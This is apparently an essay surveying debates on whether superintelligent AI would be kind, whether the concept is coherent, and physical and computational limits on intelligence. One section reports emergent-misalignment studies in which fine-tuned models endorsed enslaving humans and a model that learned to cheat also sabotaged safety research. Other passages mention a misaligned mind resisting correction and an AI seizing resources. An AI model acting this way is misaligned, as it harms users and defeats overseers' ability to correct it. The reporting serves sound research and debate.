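J. Storrs Hall is much more hopeful in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI* (2007). He argues that people have become better mostly because they have become smarter. By his account, people forty thousand years ago lived in tribes of a few hundred that were almost constantly at war. Human genes have hardly changed since then, but people now live largely at peace in societies that span continents. Hall thinks that lying, cheating and stealing are beneficial only in the very short term, and that smarter agents are more likely to see this.

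Hall expects AIs to have further advantages. They could live indefinitely, so a bad reputation would harm them for longer. They might let others inspect their code, which would make their promises easier to trust. They could also lack the rage and jealousy that evolution gave humans. Hall thinks these traits could survive repeated self-improvement, because an AI probably wouldn't consider it an improvement to forget game theory or become less trustworthy.

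The history is weaker evidence than it looks. If genes have hardly changed, what improved was mainly people's ideas and institutions, and a brilliant mind could know all about these without sharing their aims. Hall also points out that criminals tend to have lower IQs, but poverty may contribute to both crime and low IQ, and clever criminals may be better at avoiding arrest.

Experiments provide better support for part of his argument. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, divided people into groups with higher and lower intelligence and had them play games with others in their own group. One game was a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, with these payoffs to each player:

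| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

A player earns more in any single round by defecting, whatever the partner does. But suppose that each round has a 75% chance of leading to another, which makes four rounds on average, and that the partner responds to a defection by defecting from then on. A player who always cooperates can then expect 4 × 48 = 192 points, compared with 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 for one who defects from the start.

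Intelligence had a large positive effect on cooperation in the long run. In a 2014 version of the work, the groups began with similar rates of cooperation, but the more intelligent groups then approached full cooperation while cooperation in the others declined. When further rounds were less likely, the difference between the groups disappeared.

More intelligent players cooperated more, but this looks more like prudence than kindness. The effect was strong in games where taking an immediate gain meant losing more later. Proto and colleagues suggest that less intelligent players more often neglect a rule they know, such as "keep cooperating", and take the immediate gain. Agreeableness, a personality trait closer to kindness, raised cooperation only temporarily.

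Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that players cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they knew how intelligent their partners were, because more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. In one version of another game, where both players gain by coordinating but prefer different outcomes, this knowledge led the more intelligent players to try to force the outcome they preferred. Humans would be the less able partners in any dealings with a transhuman mind.

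Hall thinks even a vastly superior AI would gain from trading with us. Suppose an AI can make eight widgets or four gadgets an hour, and a person can make one of either per hour. In an eight-hour day, the AI makes 64 widgets, the person makes eight gadgets, and they trade 12 widgets for the eight gadgets. The AI ends up with 52 widgets and eight gadgets, which would have taken it eight and a half hours to make alone. The person ends up with 12 widgets, which would have taken 12 hours to make alone.

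This shows that trade is better for both than no trade, but the AI might also be able to seize the person's workshop and run a copy of itself there. The copy could make 32 gadgets a day instead of eight. Hall acknowledges that AIs could differ in ability much more than humans do, which might remove the pressure to return favours, and that an agent with almost any goal has some reason to want resources for itself.

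### Feeling what others feel

Hall's argument is about what is advantageous, while Pearce argues that a callous mind is missing knowledge. Another person's pain is as much a part of the world as their height. A mind that can describe the pain but doesn't grasp what it is like has an incomplete picture of the world, however well it does on an IQ test. Pearce therefore considers the failure to understand other points of view an intellectual failure as well as a moral one.

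Pearce's model is *mirror-touch synaesthesia*, an uncommon condition in which people may feel pain when they see someone else get hurt. A mind that felt everyone's pain as its own could hardly hurt people for no reason. Pearce's "full-spectrum" superintelligence would have a far more powerful form of this ability, and would not think its own experiences mattered more just because they were its own.

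Cruelty often depends on a failure to imagine what the victim feels, so greater understanding would probably prevent some of it. But mirror-touch synaesthesia combines knowing what a pain is like with wanting it to stop, and a mind can have the first without the second. A torturer may know from experience exactly how much something hurts and choose it for that reason. For us to be safe, a smarter mind would need both, and a designer might have to build in the desire to stop the pain.

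Pearce's definition of full-spectrum superintelligence also leaves out the most worrying machines. He accepts that an unconscious computer with great mathematical and planning ability might fill the universe with suffering without knowing what it was doing. And he doubts that a truly benevolent mind would want humans to continue in their present form. It might instead rebuild us as something happier, which some people would not consider kind.

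Callousness does not seem to be an intellectual failure of the kind that intelligence tests detect, because people who score higher do not consistently show less of it. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (2013) combined 48 samples and found no consistent relationship between intelligence and any of the three *dark triad* traits, which are narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others coldly for one's own ends). This counts against the "evil genius" theory, that clever people tend to be more exploitative, and equally against the theory that less clever people turn to manipulation to compensate.

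A larger analysis of 143 studies, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (2022), reached much the same conclusion, though it found a small negative correlation between intelligence and the type of psychopathy associated with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. According to the website Clearer Thinking, the main correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.03 in the earlier analysis and from −0.06 to 0.08 in the later one. Even a correlation of 0.08 would explain less than 1% of the differences between people in these traits. In the site's own sample of 701 people, more intelligent people tended to score slightly lower on narcissism (−0.20) and sadism (−0.24), but intelligence had almost no correlation with Machiavellianism (−0.02).

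Clever people can therefore be callous or considerate, much as we would expect from the orthogonality thesis. But IQ tests don't measure the kind of understanding Pearce has in mind. The human results, like those on wisdom, also may not hold for minds far above the human range, especially since nearly all humans grew up among other people and depended on them as children.

Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazism. But two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, supported it enthusiastically. Scientists also had colleagues in many countries and among the people the Nazis persecuted, and these ties may explain their lack of support more than their intelligence does.

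### Changing a model's values

Researchers can change something like values in a language model and see whether its intelligence changes too, which they can't do quickly with a person. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (gave the existing model a little more training) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't warn the user.

The examples contained no general statements about morality. Yet when Betley and colleagues asked the new model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were malicious or otherwise badly out of line with human values. These included claims that AI should enslave humans and advice to do dangerous things. The original model almost never gave such answers. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

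A control experiment used the same kind of flawed code, but the user asked for it for a computer security class. That model did not become malicious, so the flawed code alone was not enough. The original model seems to have become malicious because the assistant in its training examples was willing to harm someone who trusted it.

Later work found the effect in other models and with other training. Edward Turner and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice, even in a model with only half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters that became stronger in the misaligned models. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to make a misaligned model behave well again. At Anthropic, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also behaved badly in other situations, including by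 sabotaging safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the bad behaviour spread much less to other situations.

These experiments suggest that intelligence and values are easy to separate in current models. A few thousand examples add very little to what such a model has already learned, so its knowledge and reasoning probably changed little, while its apparent values changed a lot. The model's understanding of ethics didn't prevent this, and researchers didn't have to make the model smarter to undo the damage.

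These results also suggest that developers may not be able to set each of a model's values separately. Teaching a model one kind of harmful behaviour made others more likely, presumably because it had learned from human writing which kinds of behaviour go together. Good behaviour may spread in the same way, which would make kindness easier to build in. But most of the answers from Betley's model were still acceptable, and the tests, which mainly showed what it would say, didn't show that it had any stable final goal.

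### Kindness that has to be built in

Some decent behaviour follows from intelligence. A mind that expects to deal with others again, needs their help and can't easily deceive them will usually do better by keeping its word, and a smarter mind will be better at recognising this. But each of those conditions could fail for a mind far above the human level. It might no longer need us, and we might be unable to tell when it was lying.

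Kindness that lasts after those conditions fail has to come from what the mind cares about. Humans get much of what they care about from evolution and upbringing. An AI would have to get it from its design and training or, if it were an uploaded human, from that person's existing character. Greater intelligence would help a mind that was already kind, because it would make fewer well-meant mistakes if it understood people better.

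Häggström, crediting the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea, pictures a mind's goal as a point that may move as the mind reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point can settle almost anywhere. If all three realist conditions hold, it always settles at the true morality. There may also be a moderate number of settling points, each attracting nearby goals. Designers would then have to start the mind close enough to kindness, though they would not have to specify kindness perfectly. They would also have to do this early, since a capable mind with the wrong goal would usually have a reason to resist correction.

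## Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

Asking whether a superintelligence would be wise or kind makes sense only if the word "superintelligence" means something. Some critics think it doesn't. Some doubt that the concept, even if coherent, captures what matters about advanced AI. These objections are easy to confuse, partly because the same people often make both.

### Ladders, squirrels and centre fielders

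The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, which makes "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. A squirrel, for example, can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years but is dim in other ways. Kelly rejected the common picture of intelligence as a ladder, with animals on the lower rungs, humans further up and AI about to climb past, because nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence.

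Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the objection more precise. Giving a mind a single score for general intelligence requires sorting tasks into types, deciding how much each type counts, and combining the results. For any way of doing this, another that is about as plausible will give a very different score.

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills, but every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than Felten because each beats him at all of those skills.

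Some invented scores show why this works:

| | Mathematics | Planning | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mind A | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Mind B | 9 | 9 | 3 |

If the three abilities count equally, Mind B averages 7 and beats the human. If persuasion counts for 80% and the others for 10% each, Mind B scores 4.2 and loses. Mind A beats the human whatever the weights. We can call Mind A smarter just by ranking the minds within each column, without a single scale of intelligence.

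Requiring an AI to beat humans at every skill would be too strict, though, because by that standard humans are not smarter than squirrels. Kelly (2015), in *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, offers a more sensible comparison. He writes that we call human minds "general purpose" because they can solve more kinds of problems than the other minds we have met. We could compare an AI with humans in the same way. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" roughly allows this, but people then have to judge which domains matter. We also know the component skills of playing centre field in baseball much better than we know those of intelligence, as a reader pointed out under Felten's post.

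It could be difficult to judge whether an AI is superintelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within the same field. A mind like that might discover new laws of physics but fail at something a child can do. They argue that such failures would not by themselves show that it lacked outstanding general intelligence. Whether it was superintelligent would depend on how much the failures mattered.

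Kelly also predicts that no single mind will do everything better than we do, because engineers always face trade-offs and a do-everything mind will lose to specialised ones. He may be right about the specialists, but a superintelligence only has to beat humans. In chess, a general mind that played at a level halfway between Carlsen and the best programs would lose to the programs but still beat every person alive. The prediction also conflicts with Kelly's main claim, because if "smarter than humans" meant nothing, nobody could predict that machines won't be smarter than humans across the board.

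### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to the word "general". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general.

He and three co-authors then made the full case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that evolution fitted humans for survival in the physical world, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who seems good at chess only because other humans are so bad at it. Writing a program that plays much better than he does is no longer particularly difficult.

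They propose three tests for any definition of the goal of AI research:

1. It must be *feasible*, so that a system could meet it at least in theory.
2. It must be *internally consistent*, so a definition of "general" intelligence must describe something that really is general.
3. It must be *assessable*, with a clear way to measure progress.

They argue that the well-known definitions of AGI all fail. Legg and Hutter's measure is not feasible, because no finite system could perform strongly in every computable environment. Definitions based on the abilities of a well-educated adult are inconsistent, because humans aren't general. OpenAI's definition, a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, cannot be assessed, because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks.

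The complaint about consistency does little to undermine the idea of superintelligence. Bostrom's definition doesn't contain the word "general". If humans are narrow, a mind has fewer abilities to master before it surpasses them, and if Carlsen is objectively poor at chess, a mind could be much better at it than he is. The online discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun as accepting something very close to superintelligence, that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent".

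Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and so could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. This is close to Deutsch's argument that humans can understand any explanation. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that because human time, memory and attention are limited, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

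An example shows how both can be right. Suppose a person has to learn a rule that turns the answers to ten yes-or-no questions into a single yes or no. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, so there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> possible rules, or about 10<sup>308</sup>. Most have no pattern. The person could still master any of them by writing out a list of 1,024 entries, as Hassabis would expect. With 40 questions, the list would have about a trillion entries, too many for anyone to write out.

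So humans are general in principle but narrow in practice, and the dispute is largely about which of these should decide whether we call them general. LeCun's later account of intelligence also makes it sound like a matter of degree. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports LeCun's view that real intelligence shows when someone solves new problems without prior training. This ability is fairly general, and some minds have more of it than others.

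### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the *No Free Lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, every method of searching for a solution performs equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally. A similar result holds for prediction, where it is easier to illustrate.

Suppose a forecaster sees whether two days are dry or wet and has to predict the third. One rule, "Same", predicts that the third day will be like the second. Another, "Change", predicts the opposite. There are eight possible three-day sequences, and this table gives the rule that is right for each:

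| First two days | Third day dry | Third day wet |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, dry | Same | Change |
| Dry, wet | Change | Same |
| Wet, dry | Same | Change |
| Wet, wet | Change | Same |

Each rule is right in four of the eight cases. No other rule can do better, because a rule gives one prediction per row, either dry or wet, and each row contains one case of each. If all eight sequences are equally likely, a meteorologist's forecasts are no more accurate than coin flips.

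Real weather tends to persist. In a place where four days out of five are like the day before, "Same" is right 80% of the time and "Change" only 20%. The theorem remains true, but the tie depended on giving every sequence the same weight, and in real weather some sequences are more likely than others.

In the online discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a reader made this point about Chollet, who had used the theorem in 2017 to argue against general intelligence. The reader wrote that superintelligent machines need only outperform humans "in this universe", and that it hardly matters if they would be equally helpless in a purely random one. A blog post, *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), compares intelligence with physical fitness. If we measured fitness by performance at an average point in the solar system, every human would score zero, since nobody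 can do anything in outer space. Yet LeBron James is plainly fitter than most people. If the theorem ruled out minds smarter than humans, it would also rule out humans being smarter than coins.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without relying on equal weights, that a system with finite energy can spend less on each task as it prepares for more of them. That is true if the tasks have nothing in common. But suppose that each of ten tasks takes 100 hours to learn, and that 90 of those hours go on the same basics, such as reading and arithmetic. Learning all ten then takes 190 hours, not 1,000. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help with others that share its structure, though learning unrelated tasks together can also make a system worse at each.

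A specialist who spent all 190 hours on one task would probably still beat the generalist at it. The paper's slogan is that we should not use one AI for both protein folding and laundry. But OpenAI's general-purpose models have since designed proteins with some help from specialised models, which suggests that a general system can do much of a specialist's work and use specialised systems for the rest. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that a broad system might match a specialist by containing specialised parts.

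### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, or SAI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

SAI passes their test of consistency because it doesn't claim to be general. It passes their test of feasibility only because they limit it to tasks that humans can do or that have *utility*. If it had to cover all possible problems, it would fail too, because the No Free Lunch theorem shows that no learner is faster than any other when averaged equally over all of them. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" serves the same purpose, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to those of "current and future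 human interest".

SAI does worse on assessability. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in two hours and Spanish in 20, while another needs 20 hours for bookkeeping and two for Spanish. Which system adapts faster depends on how much each skill counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise the same problem about intelligence itself. Goldfeder and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not precisely defined utility, and they leave that debate to others.

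SAI is also not much of an alternative to superintelligence. If an SAI needed a week to surpass humans at any one occupation, its owners could run 1,000 copies and teach each a different one. After a week, the copies together would outperform humans at all 1,000. Genewein and colleagues would count such a collection as a single system, and with enough skills it could meet their definition of superintelligence.

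### Brains, bodies and libraries

Chollet's main argument in his 2017 essay was that a brain is intelligent only as part of a larger system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. In the summary Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet also writes that our environment currently limits our intelligence more than our brains do, and that most human intelligence is in our civilisation. In another passage, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), he writes that the brain has built-in expectations about having hands that grab and eyes that move. He doubted that a human brain would last long in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea.

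Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its holders almost supernatural control over their surroundings. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this was a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's perspective. He added that the civilisation of 2017 would have seemed magical to people in 1517. They could not have worked out from an air conditioner's design that it would cool a house, because they didn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure.

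The second comparison supports Chollet at least as much as it does Yudkowsky, since human brains barely changed in those 500 years. What did change was *techne*, the term *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) uses for the ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technology. The paper treats techne as broader than intelligence, which it defines as the cognitive capacity of an individual.

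The comparison with chimpanzees shows that brains matter too. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee called Gua at home alongside their baby son. Over nine months she learned to use a spoon and respond to many phrases, but she never spoke. A human brain without culture achieves little, and so does a chimpanzee's brain surrounded by it. The psychologist Donald Hebb reportedly said that choosing between nature and nurture is like asking whether a rectangle owes its area to its length or its width, and the same applies to asking whether intelligence lies in the brain or the culture. A better brain could still get more out of the same culture.

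Machines can also learn from human culture, as language models do from an enormous amount of human writing. Models without a human body have solved famous problems in mathematics, but their weaker record with robots suggests that bodily experience may matter more for some tasks than for others.

Chollet's objection does show that a comparison between minds is incomplete until we say what resources each mind can use. Erler and Müller mention the *extended mind thesis*, on which a tool such as a notebook can be part of a person's mind. Whether or not that thesis is right, the same rule has to apply to both sides, so if an AI may use a computer and a library, the humans it is compared with may use them too.

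### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor made that comparison central in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject the habit of treating AI as a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. What matters, they argue, is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today differ little from their distant ancestors biologically, but they can change the climate of the whole planet. In that sense we are already "superintelligent" beside people without technology. AI is one more tool that increases human power, so it makes little sense to compare an AI with humans who have none. ("Normal" doesn't mean minor here, since their other examples are electricity and the internet.)

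They also doubted that AI has much room to outperform humans at most real-world tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten professional canvassers at raising donations. This suggests that AI has more room to outperform skilled humans than they thought, though it doesn't refute their prediction, because giving to charity need not be against the donor's interests.

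Their point about power is partly right, since heads of government are rarely their countries' best thinkers. Kelly mocks the belief that a great enough mind could solve most problems just by thinking, which he calls "thinkism". He argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body ages merely by reading the existing literature, because the experiments that would settle it haven't been done yet. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, likewise say that it would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

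But whether an AI adds to human power depends on who controls it. If a company's AI plans every project and the staff approve plans they can't understand, the company may be very powerful, but it would be misleading to say that the staff are. If the AI's aims differed from theirs, they could not use its abilities. To count AI as one of our tools, we have to assume that it will keep doing what we want, and people worry about superintelligence largely because they doubt this.

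Narayanan and Kapoor's position has since become easier to reconcile with the existence of superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor and colleagues describe advanced AI as transformative and want evidence about the prospects of recursive self-improvement. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's capabilities do. They now oppose the view that superintelligence would remove those limits by itself. Someone could accept all of this and still expect a mind far above the human level within a few years.

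### No best way to decide

The economists Dominitz and Manski analyze the concept using decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. A decision maker chooses from a set of possible actions, and the value of each action depends on the *state of nature*, meaning the way the world is. The decision maker doesn't know which of the possible states is the true one.

Suppose a farmer must choose a crop without knowing whether the season will be dry or wet. The numbers are profits:

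| Crop | Dry season | Wet season | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | 8 |
| B | 0 | 12 | **6** | 0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 2 | **3** |
| D | 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 1 | 4 |

Crop D is *dominated*, because C does better in either season, so nobody should plant it. Reasonable methods lead to different choices among the remaining crops. A Bayesian gives each season a probability and chooses the crop with the highest average, which is B if the seasons are equally likely. Under the *maximin* rule, the farmer chooses the crop with the best worst case, which is A. *Regret* is the gap between what the farmer gets and the most they could have got in that season. Under the *minimax-regret* rule, the farmer chooses the crop with the smallest maximum regret, which is C.

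Decision theory does not rank any of these methods as more intelligent than the others, so we should not think of a superintelligence as having found the one correct way to decide. Dominitz and Manski also deny that intelligence is the ability to do the calculations, since nobody thinks an abacus is smarter than its user.

They suggest that intelligence, rather than being meaningless, might be a general ability to specify a realistic set of possible states. For example, someone who wrongly rules out a dry season is too certain, while someone who seriously considers a season of molten lead is ignoring what we know. They acknowledge that "realistic" is vague, but some people are clearly better at specifying such a set than others.

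In the farmer's example, one mind could also outdo another by forecasting the season or by inventing a better crop. With a reliable forecast, all three methods would choose B for a wet season and A for a dry one. If the mind invented a crop that earned 5 in a dry season and 13 in a wet one, every method would prefer it to the other four. Finding things out and thinking of new options are much of what people mean by intelligence, and neither depends on there being a best decision rule.

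No amount of intelligence can make up for missing data, as Dominitz and Manski's own example shows. In an American election poll from May 2024, 54.4% of the people who answered favoured Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of those contacted had answered. Without assumptions about those who didn't answer, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Polling ten times as many people wouldn't help much if the response rate stayed the same.

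A superintelligence with the same answers would face the same gap. It might narrow the gap by finding different data, for example by persuading some of the people who didn't respond to answer, though humans can do that too. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that present AI methods will outperform humans at this kind of problem, largely because machine learning researchers tend to assume that people who didn't respond resemble those who did. This is a criticism of a common practice, which a capable AI could avoid by learning better methods from the economists' own papers. They accept that a different form of intelligence might one day find a clear answer that humans can't yet imagine.

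### Contradictory, vague or overrated?

Critics who call superintelligence incoherent could mean that the concept contradicts itself. No Free Lunch and the feasibility test support this only for a mind that would beat every rival at every possible problem. Leike and Hutter had already proved that no such mind can exist, and the main definitions of superintelligence don't require one. Müller and Cannon object that "intelligence" changes its meaning within an argument about risk. Even if they are right, that flaw in the argument would not make the concept contradictory.

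The case for calling the concept vague is much stronger. Kelly's many dimensions, Chilson and Schwitzgebel's rival scoring models, Chollet's emphasis on surroundings and the economists' undefined "realistic" all support it. But vague concepts can still be usable. No exact income makes a person rich, and there is no single correct way to weigh a house against a pension, yet a billionaire is rich by any sensible measure. A mind that beat large teams of experts at nearly everything they tried would just as clearly be superintelligent. Vagueness causes more trouble in borderline cases, especially in law. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a borderline judgement about what counts as superintelligence could decide whether somebody goes to prison.

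Narayanan and Kapoor's objection leads to a different verdict, that superintelligence may be a clear enough idea but won't matter in the way people expect. Chollet's claim that the environment is the bottleneck and Kelly's attack on thinkism support the same verdict. Thorstad's doubts about growth are separate, because they concern whether such a mind will arrive at all. The verdict is a prediction about laboratories, courts, companies and voters, so nobody can defend it by analysing the word "superintelligence". If AI became far better than any research team at designing drugs, and patients still received new ones no faster ten years later, the sceptics would have been right about medicine. They would have been wrong if the same AI had found ways to shorten the trials.

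## How far above human ability could a mind get?

Even if a mind far above the human level is a coherent idea, the best humans might already be close to the highest level possible. Humans have already reached that level at some tasks. For example, nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful ten-year-old, who never loses.

The same can happen with serious problems. One example is finding the *minimum spanning tree* of a network, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all its points. For decades, the fastest method that didn't rely on chance took a number of steps proportional to the size of the network, multiplied by a factor that would not exceed about 4 in any network that could exist. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 three computer scientists published a method without that factor and credited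 its main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra. Any method has to look at every link, so further improvements can reduce the number of steps only by a constant factor. The AI solved a famous problem, but people had already come very near the limit.

A mind can be superintelligent only if it is possible to do most tasks better than humans do. How much better is a separate question.

### Room above the best humans

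The usual argument for room above humans starts with the constraints under which human brains evolved.

- **Birth:** A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size. (Some anthropologists think the mother's energy supply limits growth before birth more than her pelvis does.)
- **Energy:** An adult's brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy, or some 20 watts. For most of human history, a hungrier brain would have raised the risk of starvation.
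- **Speed:** The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, so they take 1.5 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time.

Engineers can ignore all three. They can fill a warehouse with chips and supply it with a billion watts.

A designed mind could therefore be larger and faster than a brain, but it wouldn't necessarily think better. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, and among people, brain volume correlates with IQ at only about 0.24. If the returns to extra size and speed diminish quickly, removing the brain's limits on them would achieve little.

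Bostrom's 2014 book gives a stronger argument, based on timing. A species starts a technological civilisation soon after it becomes capable of doing so. Humans took up farming only about 10,000 years ago, too recently for evolution to have made them much smarter since. Humans are therefore probably near the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilisation, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that were also the maximum for any mind. The argument doesn't establish how much higher the maximum is, but AI results in chess, Go and now mathematics have shown that the best humans were well below it in those fields.

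### Six kinds of limit

Genewein and colleagues say that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they list six kinds of limit in support. The table gives an example of each.

| Kind of limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light |
| Real time | Watching a drug's effects over ten years takes ten years, unless someone can simulate them accurately |
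| Physical manipulation | Building a factory takes time, energy and materials |
| Ignorance | No instrument measures with perfect precision |
| Complexity | Some problems need more steps than any computer could carry out |
| Logic | No program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop |

They acknowledge that such a list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as cure ageing. For that, we would need to know how close each limit is.

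### Energy and speed

According to *Landauer's principle*, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, this limit is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* considers how the principle applies to the brain.

How close a brain comes depends on how much computing it does. Joe Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for a report published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, at a minimum of 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit, the minimum power is 10<sup>15</sup> × 1,000 × 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup>, or 0.003 watts. The brain uses nearly 7,000 times as much.

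Computers are further from the limit. The largest AI data centre in November 2026 had about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Separate Epoch AI figures show that the largest sites have about the computing power of a million H100s, an Nvidia chip that can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A site with a billion watts and a million such chips would use about 10<sup>−12</sup> joules per operation. That is about 350,000 times the minimum, on the same assumption about erased bits.

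This minimum applies only to erasing information. In principle, a computer could do any calculation in reversible steps and so use less energy.

Energy also limits speed. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, shows that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Dividing the energy among more processors does not change the total. A one-kilogram computer that used all the energy in its mass could perform 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second, about 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> times as many as the whole data centre. Lloyd warns that nobody may ever reach such limits.

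Exponential growth would use up even that much room surprisingly soon. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site would pass Lloyd's one-kilogram limit in about 58 years.

### Searches that double

Suppose a planner has to make n yes-or-no decisions and wants to know whether any combination meets a list of requirements. Trying every combination takes up to 2<sup>n</sup> steps, so each extra decision doubles the work. If the data centre tried one combination per operation, it could handle 94 decisions in a year. A computer a million times faster could handle only 114, because a million is about 2<sup>20</sup>.

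*Computational capacity of the universe* (Lloyd) estimates that all the matter in the universe can have performed at most about 10<sup>120</sup> operations since the universe began. That would be enough to check every possible combination of 398 yes-or-no decisions, at one operation per combination.

A better method can help more than a faster computer. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm for *3-SAT*, the version of this problem in which each requirement involves at most three of the decisions. With this algorithm, each extra decision multiplies the work by about 1.62 instead of 2. Ignoring overheads, the same data centre could then handle 136 decisions in a year, 42 more than before. Making the data centre a million times faster but keeping the original method would add 20.

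Computer scientists had widely assumed that every method for 3-SAT must run into exponential growth of this kind. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI proofs that this assumption, called the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, is false. For every positive ε, there is a method whose work grows roughly as 2<sup>εn</sup>. With ε = 0.1, a million times more computing would add about 200 decisions instead of 20.

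Nothing has changed in practice yet. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. But a limit that people believed applied to all possible minds turned out not to exist, which is a reason for caution about other unproved limits.

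The most famous of these is P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Aaronson lowered his confidence in it from 97% to 95% after the October proofs, then raised it to 96% in November, when AI proved a related conjecture called VP ≠ VNP. That result concerns the *permanent* of an n × n grid of numbers, a sum over all the ways of choosing one number from each row and column. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of n, no matter how intelligent the mind doing the calculation is.

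But most of these results are about the worst case, and real problems are often much easier. Engineers routinely solve practical versions of the planner's problem with hundreds of thousands of variables. No computer can search every possible game of chess, so a superintelligence probably couldn't play provably perfect chess, but programs already play far better than any human. Genewein and colleagues point out that for many problems, the only way to learn how well a shortcut works may be to find it and run it. We can therefore rarely use complexity theory to predict what a superintelligence could not do.

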